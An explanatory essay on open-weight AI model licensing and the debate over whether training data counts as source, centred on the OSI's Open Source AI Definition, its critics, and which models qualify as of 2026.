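Some programmers think licenses on model weights have no legal force. A license permits what copyright would otherwise forbid, but US copyright protects only works with a human author, and an automatic process produces the weights. Copyright in source code does carry over to the compiled program, which is also a machine's output. It is awkward for model developers to claim that copyright in training text carries over to the weights in the same way, because they rarely own most of that text and often argue in court that training transforms it into something new.

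Developers can argue that people's choices of data, architecture and training method are creative enough to deserve copyright protection. The law is unsettled. A developer may also have a contract claim against anyone who clicked to accept the terms before downloading. That claim is weaker against someone who got a copy from another person and never agreed to the terms.

If copyright doesn't cover weights, display requirements and bans on commercial use lose most of their force. Permissive licenses keep some of their value, because they still reassure users that the developer won't sue, and Apache's patent grant doesn't depend on copyright. Large companies act as though the licenses bind them. Interconnected reports that US hosting companies were signing agreements with Moonshot for K3. They would rather pay than test the license in court, and they may also want Moonshot's cooperation. A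 hobbyist who ignores a badge requirement faces little risk whether or not copyright covers weights.

### The mix in late 2026

Permissive licenses are still common among leading open-weight models, but several of the largest recent ones do not have them. Old Zhang's AI Learning names DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM (from the Chinese company Z.ai) as the main examples of MIT and Apache-2.0 releases over the previous two years. It expects developers to keep using these licenses for their weaker models but restrict or withhold their best ones. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen 3.6-Plus only as a paid service. Meta's split between Muse Glimmer and the much larger Muse Spark Open fits the same pattern.

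An exact share would depend on which models count as leading, and the usual figures cover the use of all open-weight models, including those with restrictive licenses. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, were open-weight in August 2026. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from the cloud company Vercel, where open-weight models grew from 7% of traffic in December 2025 to 56% in August. The growth in hosted use also helps to explain the new license terms. Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 and Muse Spark Open all set a threshold of $20 million a year, and all three let people run the model at home for private use without asking permission.

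## Whether training data is part of the source

Mistral 7B, Qwen3 and gpt-oss all come under Apache-2.0, but on the replicability view they are still not open source. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A work is open source only if people receive the form in which they would prefer to modify it.
2. For a model, that form is the training data and the training code.
3. So a model released as weights alone is not open source, whatever its license.

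The first premise is criterion 2 of the Open Source Definition (OSD), applied to models. Most of the dispute is about the second.

### How people change a model

The main objection to the second premise is that people change models by fine-tuning the weights. Julia Ferraioli defended a data requirement in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a thread on the OSI's forum while the OSI was drafting its AI definition. Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, answered that nobody rebuilds a published model to check the build, the way the Linux distribution Debian rebuilds software packages. Retraining is expensive and doesn't produce an identical model, and people who do train from scratch want a better model.

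The objection is also about cost. Thierry Carrez, the OSI's vice chair, said at a public session that rebuilding models is not a practical goal for open source AI if only a handful of companies and governments can afford it (Brockmeier 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). An r/LocalLLaMA member quoted in *DIY AI Reorganization*, another page of Lee and colleagues' working notes, doubted that Meta's training code would run outside Meta's cluster. The same member thought arguing over definitions was unhelpful, but still wanted a community institute that would maintain an open dataset and train a top model from it about once a year.

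Those who count training data as source reply that cost is irrelevant to what source is. If a program cost $100,000 to compile, its binary would still not be source code. Two commenters under Brockmeier's article added that people can already rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that few people had computers or compilers in the early days of open source either. These replies answer the claim that training data is useless, but they are weaker against criterion 2, which concerns the form people prefer to work with, because cost is a large part of why people prefer one form to another.

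A commenter in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition* argued that if every compiled copy of the database program PostgreSQL vanished, anyone with the source code could compile it again, but if the same happened to Llama's weights, nobody outside Meta could recreate them. However, criterion 2 is about modifying rather than rebuilding, and people can modify weights without rebuilding them.

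Some modifications do need the data. Suppose a hospital discovers that a model learned from patient records that should not have been in its training data. With the data and code, the hospital could delete the records and retrain the model. Without them, it would have to rely on "unlearning", which adjusts the weights to suppress particular knowledge. A data scientist in Ferraioli's thread cited studies of unlearning as a reason not to require data. However, testing can only show that the model no longer reveals the records in response to the questions tried, not that it retains nothing from them. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the critic Gary Marcus claims more broadly that users of open-weight models can't customize them to "remotely the same degree".

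Data also helps people find problems with a model. Another participant in the thread pointed to *What's In My Big Data?*, a project that searched published training sets and found text from well-known benchmarks. A model trained on such text may score well on those benchmarks through memorization. This is a good reason to publish data, but it supports the freedom to study a model, not the premise about modifying it.

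The second premise is too strong. A developer who has the weights, data and code will fine-tune the weights for a small change, and edit the data and retrain for the next major version, so neither form is preferred for every purpose. But the conclusion needs only a weaker premise that is much harder to deny, namely that for some important changes the preferred form includes the data and code.

### Weights as icons

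Members who hold the license view can accept all of this and still say that open source never required releasing datasets and training code. They compare weights to a program's icons to make this point. One member called the demand for datasets and training code "an insane ask" that had appeared only with machine learning. Another described weights as "hardcoded values" like those in any other software project.

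They are right about ordinary practice. An open source game can include a finished picture without the artist's working files, and few people would say it was no longer open source. The OSD also does not require programs to be reproducible. A member who says a model must be "completely replicable" is therefore holding it to a stricter standard than programmers apply to each other's work.

The comparison is also weak because changing a program's icons doesn't affect how it works, whereas changing a model's weights makes it a different model. If weights are just an asset that comes with the inference code, then only the code is open source, and it is the least important part of the release.

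### What the OSAID requires

The OSI gave its own answer in the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) of October 2024. As the Open Source Initiative words it, a developer must release three things:

- **Code:** everything used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an OSI-approved license.
- **Weights:** under terms that the OSI approves. It avoided the word "license" because nobody yet knows whether weights need one.
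- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

The data information must cover all the training data, including data the developer can't share, and describe where it came from and how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it. It must also list every dataset that is public or for sale and where to get it. The same requirements apply when a developer claims to release only "open source weights". An approved license is therefore not enough to meet the OSAID. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) makes the same point about the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report, half of which have an OSI-approved license but do not necessarily meet the OSAID.

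The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains why developers must publish their training code even though the Open Source Definition never required anyone to publish a compiler. Compilers are standardized, so a programmer can use a different one, but each developer has its own training code. The FAQ also sorts training data into four classes.

| Class | What it covers | What the developer must provide |
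|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, change and reshare | The data |
| Public | Data that anyone can inspect while it stays online | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, sometimes for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer can't share, such as personal information | A detailed description |

The first row goes further than the definition, which calls for a list of public data but does not explicitly require developers to publish data they are free to share. The Open Source Initiative's later summary, *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), is looser still, requiring "either the training data or a detailed account" of how the developer built it. A company that could lawfully publish its dataset but preferred to keep it from competitors would fail under the FAQ but might pass under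 the summary.

### Why it does not require all the data

The OSI doesn't require all training data mainly because many laws that let a developer train on data don't let the developer pass it on. Medical records are the usual example, and the FAQ adds Indigenous knowledge and works in the public domain in one country but not another. The OSI argues that requiring all the data would shrink open source AI to a tiny niche. Under the OSAID, a hospital can instead use the description of another hospital's data to assemble the same kind of dataset from its own patients. The OSI also reports that volunteers who worked on the definition thought the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a system than the data did.

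The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia model on the Pile, a public dataset, and documented the model unusually well. The site hosting the Pile then removed it because of a copyright complaint. Maffulli asked how Pythia should now be classified. If open source required the data, a model could stop qualifying because of a complaint against someone else's website. A participant called spotaws answered that losing necessary source code would be a serious concern for any project. That is true, but software authors usually have the right to share their code, whereas model developers rarely own the text they train on.

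### The critics and the OSI's reply

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that defends free software, objected within days. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024), Kühn argued that the public must be able to reproduce how a system is built, and that the OSI dropped this requirement because it did not want a definition that no existing system could meet. The OSD, by contrast, came after decades of experience with free software. Kühn also complained that the OSI had left out the writers, artists and musicians whose work is used in training sets.

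Kühn was less certain about what the rule should be. Openly licensed public data seemed ideal to Kühn, but some compromise might be acceptable, and Kühn expected that finding it would take at least a decade. Kühn proposed renaming the document "recommendations" until then and planned to run for the OSI's board on that platform.

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) that training data is a neural network's source code, that the OSI's definition allows developers to keep it secret, and that companies seemed to have co-opted the organization. He accepted the point about medical data but suggested calling such models "open weights" instead.

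Maffulli replied under the post that the definition does not permit secret data, because a developer must release all the code and all the data it can legally share. He also asked whether critics wanted open source AI built on medical data at all. The medical argument is sound for a hospital's model, but it hardly applies to general language models, which learn mostly from web pages and books. Copyright is the usual obstacle to sharing that material, and the exception for data that cannot legally be shared helps developers who copied work they have no right to redistribute.

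Even so, the charge that industry got what it wanted is hard to reconcile with the industry's reaction. Meta rejected the definition the day it came out. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) quotes a Meta spokesperson explaining that "there is no single open source AI definition". Meta said it kept its training data secret for safety reasons, but it was also fighting lawsuits over copyrighted material. A full list of sources would help the people suing, so the requirement to provide data information is demanding for a company like Meta, even though it doesn't include releasing the data itself.

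Meta was right that people disagreed about the definition, but that did not help Llama's claim to be open source. Pamela Chestek, an OSI board member, said at the session Brockmeier reported on that once a system has a commercial limitation, there is no need to discuss what its developer disclosed about the data.

A more practical criticism concerns the phrase "substantially equivalent". One participant in Ferraioli's thread doubted that anyone could build an equivalent system from a description, and did not know how to test whether a system was equivalent. Maffulli did not expect anybody to try, since a rebuild would cost a great deal and prove little. But without a test for equivalence, deciding whether a description is detailed enough is a matter of judgment, and a developer that wants the label will judge its own description generously.

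Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) took a middle position. The think tank valued the definition mainly for settling what is *not* open source AI, and considered the rules on sharing data unresolved. OSI board member Sayeed Choudhury described the OSI's text as "a stable definition, but it's not permanent". Kühn had predicted that the text would be hard to revise once people relied on it, and in December 2026 the OSI's website still listed version 1.0.

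### What forum members think of the OSI

Few of the passages that Lee and colleagues labeled concern the OSI's authority. *Terminological Rigor* counts three in which members would let trusted bodies like the OSI define open source, and refers to two that question whether such bodies deserve that trust. One supporter said the OSI had defended "the little guys" for decades and was completely right about Llama.

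The member who accused the OSI of trying to own the definition also denied that weights or data are source code. They compared the complaint about Llama to calling a video closed because it came without the software that encoded it. But they also wanted Meta to put Llama's weights under an Apache license and explain in depth how outsiders could reproduce the models, which is close to what the OSAID requires. These members were arguing about Llama's label, so their comments are poor evidence of what the forum thought of the new definition.

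### Which models qualify

Volunteers tested the draft definition on real models before the Open Source Initiative (OSI) adopted it. Five passed: Pythia, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (a US non-profit), Amber and CrystalCoder from the research group LLM360, and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mixtral failed even though it was released under Apache-2.0, a permissive license. The OSI stresses that these results are not certifications, and it does not review individual systems.

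The volunteers thought three more models, BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon, would probably pass with different licenses. Unlike Mixtral's developers, the developers of StarCoder2, a model that writes code, published the training data but released the model under a license that restricts use. StarCoder2 can therefore satisfy the replicability view while failing the license view.

McDuff and colleagues appear to contradict the list. They write that very few models conform to the OSAID and then, without giving a reason, that models such as OLMo 2 and T5 "would not". The "not" is probably a slip, since a writer who has just said that few models conform would naturally name some that do. The two sources also name different versions of OLMo, but that can't explain the disagreement over T5. The OSI's result is the better guide because the OSI checked models against the requirements, and in September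 2026 it again described OLMo as open source AI.

A stricter rule would be hard to apply even to OLMo. The Allen Institute first released its training data, Dolma, under a license that restricted use, and later switched to an open data license. Ferraioli then agreed that OLMo would meet her stricter standard, but said Pythia would not because its data had no license. Another participant objected that the institute had not checked the rights to everything in Dolma, which matters because an open license on a collection of web pages does not grant rights that the people who compiled it never had.

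### Fully open models in 2026

Fully open models include OLMo and Apertus, the Swiss national model trained on public supercomputers. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the "data recipe" the OSI asks for, but it counted a release as open if people could download its weights. The finding therefore describes prominent open-weight models and is consistent with some developers publishing their data.

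The OSI has come to view open-weight models more favorably, but it still does not call them open source. In a September 2026 statement, it agreed with the many businesses that had praised these models for widening access and keeping the market competitive. But it maintained that people can't fully study or modify them. It cited an experiment in which researchers inserted new facts into OLMo's training data and tracked how the model memorized and forgot them. The researchers needed the full dataset and copies of the model saved during training, which are not included with the final weights.

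In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the OSI adds that a few developers' choices spread widely, since about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face. Someone who fine-tunes one of these models inherits its developer's decisions about data without being able to see them.

Many smaller releases lack even a license. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* summarizes a talk by Gabriel Toscano, the OSI's research fellow, who examined about 20,000 models on Hugging Face. Nearly 60% of those labeled "open" had no license, so users could not tell what they were allowed to do with them. These models fail the license view regardless of their training data.

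Developers who want to publish their data have no standard license for it. RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on which licenses suit data, or on who should decide. The Linux Foundation, an industry body, has written a family of data licenses, but none is as well established as Apache-2.0 and MIT have long been for code.
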